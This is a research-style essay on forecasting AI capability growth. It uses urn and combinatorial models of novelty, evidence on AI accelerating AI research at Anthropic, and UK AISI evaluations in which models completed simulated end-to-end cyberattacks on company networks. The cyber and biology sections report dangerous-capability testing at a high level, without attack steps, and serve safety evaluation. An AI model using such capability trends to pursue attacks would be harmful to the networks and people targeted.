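Items can also disappear, as horse-drawn carriages did after the car. When Steel and colleagues gave every item a 1% chance of disappearing at each step, three of ten simulated runs died out and seven exploded. *The TAP equation* (2022) includes the same kind of loss and still finds that growth can be much faster than exponential. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) considers a version in which combinations of every size are equally likely to succeed, so each extra starting item halves the time until the explosion. It also cites work in which the ageing of items prevents an explosion in some cases.

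The history of human tools roughly fits the curve the equation predicts. Steel and colleagues count perhaps a dozen kinds of tools 2.6 million years ago, several hundred by the end of the last ice age and billions today. World output per person also stayed low for most of the past two thousand years and then rose sharply. But Steel and colleagues acknowledge that outside causes, such as mass production and international trade, could have raised the rate of invention and produced the same curve. *A non-ergodic framework for understanding emergent capabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the equation to AI, where a shared outside cause is just as hard to rule out.

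### More possibilities, but how many tries?

The urn with triggering grows far more slowly. With ρ = 4 and ν = 2, it produces about 10 novelties in its first 242 draws and needs nearly a thousand draws to reach 20. New items also appear more slowly as records of human activity get longer. Loreto and colleagues found that Heaps' law held with a power of 0.45 for the Gutenberg books and 0.78 for the Delicious tags, so doubling the length of the record adds only 37% more distinct words or 72% more distinct tags.

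The contrast comes mainly from the number of tries at each step. A player draws from the urn once per step, while the TAP equation gives every combination a chance. That means 1,023 tries per step with 10 items and about 10³⁰ with 100 items, more than any laboratory could make.

Suppose that new ideas come only from pairs of old ones, and that each pair tried has a 1% chance of producing one. A laboratory with 100 ideas has 4,950 pairs to try, and one with 1,000 ideas has 499,500. The second laboratory's adjacent possible is about a hundred times as large, but if each laboratory can try only 1,000 pairs a month, each will find about ten new ideas a month.

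In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman modeled economic growth as the result of researchers combining existing ideas into new ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. In his model, the number of possible combinations eventually outgrows the resources for developing them. Growth then depends on how many promising ideas people can turn into something usable.

AI could relax this limit, because a model that can run experiments increases the number of attempts as well as the number of possibilities. If each generation of models greatly increased the number of useful attempts, progress would resemble the TAP equation more than an urn with one draw per step.

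### From writing code to building better models

In one possible chain, coding ability leads to agents, agents lead to research tools and training environments, and these lead to better models. A training environment is a set of tasks that a model practises during reinforcement learning, with software that scores the results.

Coding agents needed coding ability, since they work by writing and running programs, but they also needed to stay on course through a long series of steps. In March 2024, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude Opus 3 could handle tasks that take a person about four minutes. Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

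The case for the next link is weaker. The website VibeCodeHQ reports that Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code added to Anthropic's production systems before Claude Code, and more than 80% in May 2026. But engineers can build research tools and training environments by hand. Agents make this work cheaper and faster, so they are a prerequisite only in the broad sense. The figures also don't show how much of the code was for research.

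Better models followed, but developers also added compute and improved their training methods over the same period. To isolate the effect of the agents, a company would have to withhold them from randomly chosen research teams and compare the teams' progress.

New AI abilities can also lead to further ones by bringing in money. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd argues that revenue from useful AI pays for more compute, which keeps the cycle going. By Todd's figures, which exclude Google's Gemini, the leading companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. That revenue was not strictly necessary for more compute, because investors and lenders also pay for chips.

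This second chain makes it harder to tell unlocking from a common cause. Suppose sales of coding agents pay for chips, and those chips make the next model better at both coding and translation. An experiment that held compute fixed would show no link from coding to translation. In the historical record, however, the earlier coding ability would have helped cause the later gain in translation.

### How much AI research does AI do?

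Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work that Claude led. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes AI's share of research as one of three measures for the public to follow.

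Claude's share of research can rise without people getting more done. If people still do 100 units of research and Claude adds 35 units that nobody would otherwise have bothered to do, Claude's share is 26%. Whether progress speeds up depends on how useful those 35 units are.

Claude also wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to the company's securities filing, cited in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). In the third quarter, engineers contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. These figures measure the amount of code and who wrote it, but not how useful it was.

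Staff estimates are no more reliable. VibeCodeHQ reports that in a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic employees, the median estimate was that the company's best models let them produce about four times as much. METR (2026) had criticised another staff survey, which Anthropic had cited in its February risk report, for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also pointed to its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

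The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks on it, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

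Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's version of the capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The result also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could be read as showing one step up, at Claude Mythos, and no other change of pace.

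METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. This is the most direct evidence for the last link in the coding chain, but it is a judgement rather than an experimental result, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

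A rough calculation suggests that Claude speeds up research more by helping with work that people lead than by leading projects itself. If Claude took over 26% of the work and did it instantly, the rest would take people 74% of the original time, and research would go 1.35 times as fast. Attributing 80% of a doubling to AI implies a factor of about 1.8. The inference could fail if METR's estimate is too high or if Claude's share rose sharply after August.

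Under Anthropic's safety policy, the threshold for dramatic acceleration is progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In the public version of a report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had crossed it, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

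### Harder ideas, scarce chips and busy people

Progress at Anthropic has sped up far less than the writing of code, so much of the extra code must have added little to the models' measured abilities. Some of it presumably served other purposes, and some parts of research don't speed up when code is written faster. If coding takes half of a project's time, making it instant only doubles the project's pace.

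New ideas may also become harder to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) compared the growth of several technologies with the number of people working on them. They found that, by the time of their study, doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving at a steady rate because the industry kept adding people.

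Unlike better chips, better AI models can add research effort. Let A be the level of AI ability. Suppose research effort grows as A^λ and the effort needed for each 1% improvement grows as A^β. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ − β). If λ is larger than β, each improvement speeds up the next. If β is larger, growth slows even when AI does all the research. A widening adjacent possible does not show which is larger, because the additional ideas could be worse or harder to test than those researchers have already used.

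Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The faster pace had also lasted only about a year, a short time for diminishing returns to show up.

Compute limits how many ideas researchers can try, since they have to test new training methods on chips. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The Decoder reports that compute would limit the pace even in Anthropic's scenario of full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors.

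When compute is scarce, choosing the right experiments matters more. Anthropic tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude did so 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web. But in the 2026 paper *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that Claude still has large gaps in choosing a project's goals.

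People's attention is limited too. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026, agents in interactive use at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80% of the delays in Claude's sessions came from waiting for a person. If agents learned to check one another's work reliably, employees would have less to read and the agents could make more attempts.

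## Can an urn model be fitted to the record of AI capabilities?

Nobody appears to have published a fit of the urn with triggering to a dated list of AI abilities. The closest work applies Kauffman's equation to finished language models, analyses technical records attempt by attempt, or estimates the knowledge in a model that hasn't yet appeared in its output. To fit the urn directly, a researcher would first have to decide what the draws, colours and clock represent.

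### What the draws and colours would stand for

The natural choices differ between the three levels of evidence.

| Level | Draw | Colour | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run | A step of training | A skill | Tokens |
| Many models | One model's attempt at one task | A task that some model has passed | Number of attempts, or training compute |
| The calendar | A laboratory's attempt at a problem | A solved problem | Number of attempts, or months if nobody counted them |

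At the middle level, a released model does not correspond well to a single draw, because a draw from the urn produces only one colour and a release can pass ten new tasks at once.

Reinforcement is harder to apply to AI capabilities. The urn suits written text because words recur. *Cognitive Limits Shape Language Statistics* (Bellina and Servedio, 2025) matches a version of it to word frequencies in large collections of text. The frequency of the 8,000 or so most common words is roughly inversely proportional to rank, and that of rarer words in most languages is roughly inversely proportional to the square of rank. These frequencies include every repeat of a word, but a list of AI firsts contains no repeats, because once a model can translate, nobody records translation as having been "drawn" again. The number of extra copies, ρ, therefore has no obvious counterpart in the list.

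The urn model also has no equivalent of a failed attempt. Every draw produces a colour, familiar or new, but many attempts at an unsolved problem produce nothing.

A company could supply the missing repeats by logging which skill each successful request to its model used. If ν is below ρ, the share of drawn colours that appear exactly once approaches ν/ρ after many draws, so a log in which half the skills appear only once would suggest a ratio of about 1/2. But independent draws from a suitable Zipf list would give the same share. Customers' habits may also have little to do with how developers discover new abilities. For example, heavy use of translation doesn't obviously make a laboratory less likely to find something new on its next attempt.

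Another option is to treat ρ simply as a measure of how quickly novelties become rarer as attempts accumulate. Under the modified rule that turns the urn into a Poisson–Dirichlet process, a record of when novelties occurred can determine only the ratios between N₀, ν and ρ, not the value of ρ, because doubling all three leaves every probability of a novelty unchanged.

Fitting an urn model requires as much care in measuring time as in assigning colours. Erdil and Sevilla (2023) point out in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* that a model of repeated sampling can match any series of records if the user can freely choose both the distribution of results and the rate of attempts. If a researcher knows only how many months passed, and adjusts the assumed number of attempts until the urn model fits, the fit does not test the model. The number of attempts has to come from a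 separate source, such as laboratories' logs.

### Fitting the urn and its rivals

In a sound test, the researcher fixes the list of tasks, the pass marks and the clock before looking at the dates. The researcher then uses each model to calculate the probability p that the next attempt will be a novelty, based only on what came before it. The likelihood of the whole record is the product of these probabilities, with p for every attempt that was a novelty and 1 − p for every one that wasn't. For each model, the researcher chooses the settings that make the record most likely, then compares the models, allowing for the fact that a model with more settings can fit more easily.

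Next, the researcher freezes the settings and scores each model's forecasts of later data, then must repeat the whole exercise with other pass marks. One of the rival models should predict novelties from compute alone, to allow for a common cause. The researcher can then test whether adding the number of earlier abilities improves that model's forecasts.

An invented record shows why the later data matter. Suppose a laboratory logs 200 successful attempts, ten of which are the first success at a new kind of task. Those ten are attempts 1, 3, 7, 14, 25, 42, 66, 98, 138 and 185. Three urns fit this record well, all with ρ = 4:

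- a fixed urn that starts with 16 colours and never gains any (ν = −1);
- an urn without triggering, which starts with nine undrawn colours and replaces each one that the player draws for the first time (ν = 0);
- an urn with triggering, which starts with one colour and gains three after every novelty (ν = 2).

After 24 attempts, the laboratory has had four kinds of success. The chance that the next attempt gives a new kind is 12/112, or 10.7%, in the fixed urn and 9/109, or 8.3%, in the other two. Multiplying such chances over attempts 2 to 200 gives the relative likelihoods below. The first attempt is left out because it is always new in an urn. The settings are convenient values that fit well, so the best possible fits would differ slightly. The last row assumes a constant 4.5% chance of a new kind per attempt.

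| Model | Likelihood relative to the best | Expected kinds after 400 attempts | After 2,000 | After 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed urn | 0.49 | 11 | 13 | 14 |
| Urn without triggering | 1 | 12 | 15 | 20 |
| Urn with triggering | 0.65 | 14 | 32 | 101 |
| Constant chance | 0.09 | 19 | 91 | about 900 |

The record barely distinguishes the three urn models, since it is only about twice as likely under the best as under the worst. But their forecasts for 20,000 attempts range from 14 to 101. The constant-chance model predicts about 900, yet the record is only 11 times less likely under it than under the best model.

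Doubling the record to 400 attempts would not help much, because chance could easily produce 14 kinds where 12 are expected. At 2,000 attempts, the expected number of kinds is 32 (give or take about eight) for the urn with triggering and 15 (give or take two) for the urn without it. A count of 30 would then be strong evidence against both the fixed urn and the urn without triggering, but not against a fixed list with many rare items.

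### Kauffman's equation applied to language models

*A non-ergodic framework for understanding emergent capabilities in Large Language Models*, by Javier Marín, is the most direct attempt to apply the adjacent possible to AI. It adapts the TAP equation, in which new items come from combinations of old ones. The items are the tokens in a model's vocabulary, and the combinations are the texts it could produce. The model's design, its training data and the text so far limit which combinations are possible. Each step of the equation corresponds to predicting the next token, so the equation describes a finished model writing an answer, not a model's training or the progress of the field.

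Marín tested three fully trained models, GPT-2 XL, OPT and Pythia, each with 1.3 to 1.5 billion parameters, on 270 multiple-choice questions in high-school mathematics from MMLU. Marín divided the questions into easy, medium and hard groups by their position in the dataset, though later questions aren't necessarily harder. GPT-2 XL and OPT did best on the medium group, answering 20% and 8.9% of the questions correctly. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so neither model showed any ability at the task. Marín interprets the changes in accuracy between groups as phase transitions, but differences between sets of questions can't show when a model gained a skill.

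A second analysis related the three kinds of limit to performance and found a close fit, with an R² of at least 0.95 for each model. But its measure of performance was a weighted combination of the same three limits, so the fit was close by construction.

In the third experiment, Marín shuffled the answer options in 30 questions. The number of steps in the models' solutions then changed by an average of 0.29 to 0.45, depending on the model. The order of material in a prompt evidently influences the reply. This is a kind of dependence on history, but only within a single conversation, and it would exist whether the model had learned its skills independently or in a strict sequence.

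None of these experiments provides evidence about the order in which capabilities arrive. Marín did not use training checkpoints or dates of first success, and did not fit the equation to a count of capabilities.

### Records in order of attempts

Some technical fields keep much better records than AI laboratories publish. In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) collected over 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks. The data cover superconducting materials, protein structures, data-science contests and Formula 1 lap speeds, among other areas, and include 10,439 AI algorithms for 385 tasks. Yin and Wang put the attempts at each task in order and marked every one that beat the best result so far. Each attempt can therefore be treated as a draw from the urn, and each new best result as a novelty.

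They found three patterns in all nine collections. Most attempts fell within a few long stretches without a record. The number of records grew more slowly than the number of attempts but faster than the logarithm of attempts. Records also came in runs, and the longer a task had gone without one, the longer the next usually took. The number of records varied widely between tasks, and this spread grew roughly in proportion to the average number of records.

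This is strong evidence against the simplest model of independent attempts. If every attempt were an independent draw from the same distribution of results, the nth attempt would be a record with probability 1/n. A thousand attempts would yield only seven or eight records on average, and one record would not help predict when the next would come.

The evidence on the urn is less clear. Yin and Wang cite it among the models that don't reproduce all three patterns, but it shares some of them. When ν is below ρ, its growth also lies between logarithmic and linear, and its spread is proportional to the mean. Past and future waits are also linked in the urn, because after a given number of draws, a history with few novelties has usually gone longer since its last one and has a lower chance of another.

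Yin and Wang propose a different mechanism, in which a solution has very many parts, each with a score. Sometimes an innovator replaces every part at random. Otherwise the innovator tries new versions of one part until one beats the best so far, then moves on to the next part. Progress on a part is easiest when work on it begins, so one success tends to be followed soon by another. The number of records grows as n/ln n, where n is the number of attempts. Tria and colleagues derived the same growth for the urn when ν equals ρ. But all the parts in Yin and Wang's model exist from the beginning, and improving one adds no others.

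A change in the rules of 19 programming contests comes closer to an experiment. In the earlier contests, everyone could see the leading solutions immediately, but the organisers of later ones hid all solutions for the first two days. Participants set about 2.3 times as many records in open phases as in closed phases of the same length. This supports the idea that one advance helps bring about the next, because hiding a solution keeps others from building on it. But the organisers didn't assign the rule at random, and the records were improvements to a program for a single problem rather than new abilities.

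Yin and Wang expect AI to advance faster where developers publish their models and methods, but they did not test this on AI data. Their AI dataset also averages only 27 algorithms per task, compared with about 2,800 submissions per contest on the data-science site Kaggle. It comes from Papers with Code, a website that gathered published results. Researchers seldom publish methods that perform badly, so record-setting results probably make up too large a share of the attempts in the dataset.

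### Two forecasting tests

Erdil and Sevilla had earlier studied how much each new record improved on the last, using 1,731 world records in speedrunning (finishing a video game as fast as possible) and 1,552 improvements on 435 machine-learning benchmarks up to November 2021. Successive improvements shrank roughly as a power law. On the benchmarks, the tenth improvement was typically a little over a quarter of the size of the first, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the error rate divided by the success rate). A forecast based on this pattern had an average error of 10.6%, compared with 16.9% for a forecast of no further improvement. They estimated that roughly one improvement in 50 would be about ten times larger than the recent norm.

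The timing of the records also did not fit a model in which independent attempts occur at a constant rate. Under that model, each wait between records would be about 2.7 times as long as the one before, but the actual waits stayed level or lengthened slowly. Erdil and Sevilla measured waits in calendar time, so a rising rate of attempts could explain the difference. Their benchmark data end before the release of the models that now dominate the field, and the longest series contains only 14 records.

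The forecasting test most relevant to triggering uses data on electronic components. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) used 1.74 million product listings to track capabilities such as memory speed and the number of logic cells on a chip. They counted an advance when the leading products improved by at least about 26% between one observed year and the next. Among 29 hand-picked capabilities, 49 of 63 episodes of advance (77.8%) lasted a single year. With other cutoffs, from about 12% to a doubling, the share stayed between 72% and 83%.

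Short episodes don't by themselves favour any explanation. In a wider set of 204 capabilities, an advance occurred in about 11% of the years observed. If advances were independent and had an 11% chance each year, about 89% of episodes would last one year.

M'Hamdi and Jeong then tried to forecast advances in those 204 capabilities. For each of 19 test years, they fitted their models only to data from earlier years. The basic model used four facts about a capability's own history, such as its recent improvement and the time since its last advance. A fuller model added twenty indicators of the surrounding market. Two recorded whether other capabilities in the same product category had advanced recently, the kind of signal triggering would produce.

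The extra indicators made the forecasts worse. M'Hamdi and Jeong measured accuracy by the chance that a forecast ranks a year with an advance above a year without one. This chance fell by an average of 4.2 percentage points (95% interval 1.5 to 7.4), and it fell in 15 of the 19 years. The fuller model was also overconfident. Advances it gave a 20–30% chance occurred about 11% of the time.

This result does not support links between neighbouring capabilities, but it is only weak evidence against them. M'Hamdi and Jeong added the two relevant indicators along with 18 others, which could have hidden a small benefit. Capabilities in the same category also need not depend on one another. The design would still suit AI well. A researcher could forecast each year's threshold crossings from an ability's own history and the available compute, then add only the recent crossings of abilities that might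 lead to it.

### Estimating what a model has not yet shown

Ecologists have long estimated how many species they have not seen, and researchers have begun to use the same methods on language models. The Good–Turing estimate is based on items seen exactly once. If 50 of 1,000 observations are of species seen only once, the chance that the next observation will be a new species is about 5%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee that, with 10,000 independent draws, the estimate has at least a 95% chance of being within about five percentage points of the true value.

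Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used an extended form of the method to estimate how many mathematical theorems a model could name. In their main setup, they asked for 20 theorems at a time, 30,000 times. They checked the names against sources such as Wikipedia, merged different names for the same theorem, and estimated how many more would appear in 100 times as many answers. GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o (868 to 702) but had a lower estimated total (1,064 to 1,189). The largest Llama 3 model they tested named 1,432 theorems and had the highest estimated total, 1,706.

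These totals depend on a long extrapolation from rare answers and on how researchers sort the answers into kinds. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) makes this point about its own estimates of what models have yet to produce. If the sorting method treats two phrasings of one idea as different items, more items appear only once, and the estimated chance of something new is too high. A researcher who splits AI abilities too finely would overestimate the supply of novelties in the same way.

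Li and colleagues also assume that each theorem turns up at its own rate, regardless of which others the model has named. Their calculation therefore contains no triggering, in which naming one theorem would make another possible. It estimates what a finished model already knows, not the adjacent possible, which is what the model could learn next.

The date a skill enters a record of AI abilities may be later than the date the model gained it. If someone finds a prompt in June that reveals a skill the model already had in January, the record will show a novelty in June even though the model learned nothing in between. Several such discoveries close together could look like triggering when they were caused by a better method of questioning. Testing the January model with the June prompt would reveal the mistake.

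A successful Good–Turing estimate can't show whether novelties are linked, either. A Poisson–Dirichlet process with a above 0 fits a growing urn and a fixed list equally well. After a large number n of draws from this process, about aD of the D distinct items seen have appeared exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next item is new is therefore about aD/n, which is close to the chance given by the process's rule.

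## What would an urn fit say about when dangerous capabilities appear?

An urn model fitted to a good record of AI abilities would give the chance that the next attempt produces something new. To forecast when a particular capability will appear, such as the ability to carry out a whole cyberattack unaided, a safety team would also have to know what that capability depends on.

### Something new, but which thing?

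Under the Poisson–Dirichlet rule with a = 0.5 and θ = 1, a record of 100 draws and 20 distinct items gives an 11% chance that the next item will be new. To get the chance of a new dangerous ability, a forecaster has to multiply this by the share of new abilities that are dangerous. The result is 0.2% if that share is one in 50 and 2.2% if it is one in five. The 100 draws fit both assumptions equally well, because the rule uses only how many items have appeared and how often.

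Zabell (1992), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, examines what we can reasonably believe about kinds of things nobody has thought of yet. A naturalist exploring new terrain may expect to see black crows, but one who has never heard of giant pandas cannot give them a probability before coming across one. In 1838, Augustus De Morgan proposed a rule that leaves room for such surprises. If a forecaster knows of t kinds in advance and then makes N observations, the rule gives a probability of 1/(N + t + 1) that the next observation will be a new kind. When t is zero, this is the Poisson–Dirichlet rule with a = 0 and θ = 1.

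De Morgan's justification for the rule was unclear. Zabell uses Kingman's mathematics to justify it, ignoring the species' names and keeping only the pattern of repeats, such as the fact that the first and seventh animals were the same species. Swapping crows and pandas throughout the record would not change its probability. A forecaster can then have opinions about how common the most abundant species is, or the second most abundant, without having any about which species those are.

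Zabell compares this to a coin that lands on one side twice as often as the other. Someone who knows the size of this bias but not which side it favours must still give heads a probability of 1/2.

With infinitely many possible species, a forecaster can't give them all the same probability above zero, because the total would be more than 1. To forecast a named species, the forecaster therefore has to favour some species over others, and the pattern of repeats gives no reason to favour any particular one. Zabell deals with the case where a is zero, but the rule for a above zero doesn't use names either.

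Many dangerous AI capabilities differ from the panda in that people have already named them. Safety teams can therefore estimate their probabilities, but they must base those estimates on knowledge of AI and the tasks involved. As a rough guide from the past record, if two of the first 20 abilities were dangerous, a forecaster might assume that 10% of later ones will be too. But if each ability changes which others become possible, a larger share of later abilities may be dangerous.

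The assumed share of new kinds that are dangerous can matter as much as the choice of urn. In the invented laboratory record of 200 attempts and ten kinds of success, the urn with triggering predicted about 22 further kinds by attempt 2,000, and the urn without triggering predicted about five. If 5% of new kinds are dangerous, the chance of at least one dangerous kind by then is about two in three with triggering and 22% without. If only 1% are dangerous, the chances are 20% and 5%.

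### How much warning four steps would give

Suppose a dangerous capability requires four steps in a fixed order, and each takes six months on average. The chance of completing a step in any given month doesn't depend on how long the laboratory has already worked on it. The capability then takes two years on average. The table compares it with a capability that takes the same average time but arrives in a single jump.

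| Situation | Average wait remaining | Chance of arrival in the next six months |
|---|---|---|
| No steps completed | 24 months | 2% |
| One step completed | 18 months | 8% |
| Two steps completed | 12 months | 26% |
| Three steps completed | 6 months | 63% |
| Single jump, not yet made | 24 months | 22% |

The 2% comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes how many events occur when they come at random at a steady average rate. With an average of one step every six months, the chance of four or more in six months is 1 − (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6)/e, where e is about 2.718.

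The single-jump capability is far more likely than the four-step one to arrive in the first six months, which a forecaster who knew only their shared two-year average would miss. Its chance of arriving in the next six months stays the same however many years pass without it. With the four-step capability, an evaluator who can see the steps can tell that it is getting closer.

The warning is longer if four components can arrive independently and in any order. If the last one arrives after two years on average, each component takes about 11.5 months on average. The chance of having all four within the next six months is then 3% at the start and rises to 41% once three are in place.

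When preparations begin also makes a large difference. Suppose a safety team needs three months to build safeguards against the four-step capability. It has a 61% chance of finishing in time if it starts when the third step is complete, and a 91% chance if it starts one step earlier.

These figures depend on the assumed steps and their average times, and an urn fit provides neither. Time in an urn model is measured in draws, so a forecaster also has to know how many attempts laboratories will make each month.

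### When capabilities arrive together

Links between capabilities also affect how many arrive at once. Suppose two dangerous capabilities each have a 10% chance of appearing this year. If they are independent, the chance of both is 1%, and the chance of at least one is 19%.

Now suppose both need the same prerequisite, which has a 20% chance of appearing this year, and each then follows half the time. Each capability still has a 10% chance of appearing, but the chance that both appear rises to 5% and the chance that at least one appears falls to 15%. If one appears, the chance of the other is 50%, compared with 10% if they are independent.

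The difference grows with the number of capabilities. If five capabilities each have a 10% chance of appearing in a given year, an average of 0.5 appear per year in both cases.

| | Independent | Shared prerequisite |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the five | 41% | 19% |
| Three or more of the five | 0.9% | 10% |

The wide spread between histories of the urn with triggering comes from the same kind of dependence.

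A common cause, such as a large increase in compute that makes each capability possible half the time, would produce the same figures. Either way, a safety team should prepare for several capabilities to appear at once.

### From single cyber skills to whole attacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models on both component cyber security skills and whole attacks. Each narrow task requires a model to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. AISI's cyber ranges are simulated networks where a model must carry out an attack from beginning to end. One range, called The Last Ones, represents a company network. The attack requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours.

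Models completed expert-level narrow tasks, which test component skills, before any model completed The Last Ones. No model could complete the narrow tasks before April 2025, according to AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a summary of AISI's results. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. If the first expert-level success came soon after April 2025, there was about a year's warning before a model completed The Last Ones.

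Setting a higher pass mark for the component skills shortens the warning before a model can complete the whole attack. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 52.4% of the expert-level tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% and completed the whole attack, The Last Ones, in two of ten attempts. Only Mythos Preview had completed it before. With a pass mark of 50%, the component skills might have appeared only one version before the whole attack in OpenAI's series.

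All-or-nothing scoring would produce this order too, so the order is not evidence that the component skills unlocked the whole. If the 32 steps were equally hard, a model that got each one right 95% of the time would complete 19% of attempts, and a model at 98% would complete 52%.

When a capability appears also depends on how much compute testers use. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI paper, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on The Last Ones and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of the compute used during the attempt, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails with little compute may therefore succeed with more.

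AISI has also tried to measure the pace of progress on the narrow tasks. It estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they would take a human expert. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was every 4.7 months. Over a year, task length would grow to 2.8 times its starting value at the first rate and 5.9 times at the second.

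AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend. The estimates for these models are very uncertain, because only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI warns that its evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular threshold.

By then, The Last Ones was becoming too easy, so AISI built harder ranges. One of them, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, about seven months after a model first completed The Last Ones.

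AISI took five months to build Zero Energy. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). If the length of tasks that models could complete was still doubling every 4.7 months, it more than doubled during those five months.

No GPT-5.6 Sol run completed the harder range, and every GPT-6 Astra run did. An evaluator who tracked only completed runs would have seen no partial success to warn them. Results on the easier range did give a warning, but nobody knew that success on the harder one would follow within seven months.

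The result also falls short of a complete real-world attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the model's cyber safeguards were switched off, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. Even so, OpenAI judges that both models have crossed its "Critical" cyber threshold, and Constantin reports that AISI's findings support this judgement.

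### From biological knowledge to laboratory help

The record in biology is harder to interpret, because researchers can't safely test whether a model could enable a biological attack. Instead, they test its knowledge and how well it can help plan experiments and solve problems in the laboratory.

The best models have far surpassed the 38% that experts with doctorates or equivalent experience scored on AISI's biology questions. But AISI says knowledge alone is far from enough to match the laboratory support that a researcher with a doctorate can give. Models also made considerable progress in writing experimental protocols and solving laboratory problems during AISI's two years of testing.

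Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AISI's studies also found novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a language model's help. The models were much more useful than experts with doctorates for working out why an experiment had failed. Such help is closer to a dangerous capability than answering questions is, but success in a supervised study doesn't show that a novice could complete a dangerous project alone.

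All these skills improved over the same two years, so a common cause could explain the pattern as well as a chain of prerequisites could.

Some developers have, in effect, treated strong component skills as a reason to act before anyone had demonstrated the whole capability. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

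### How forecasts of AI progress have fared

Forecasters have mostly expected new AI capabilities to arrive later than they did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts by several groups. The general public underestimated progress the most, along with superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

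| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (difficult programming problems) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that models complete 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

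Todd had been more optimistic than most on both benchmarks.

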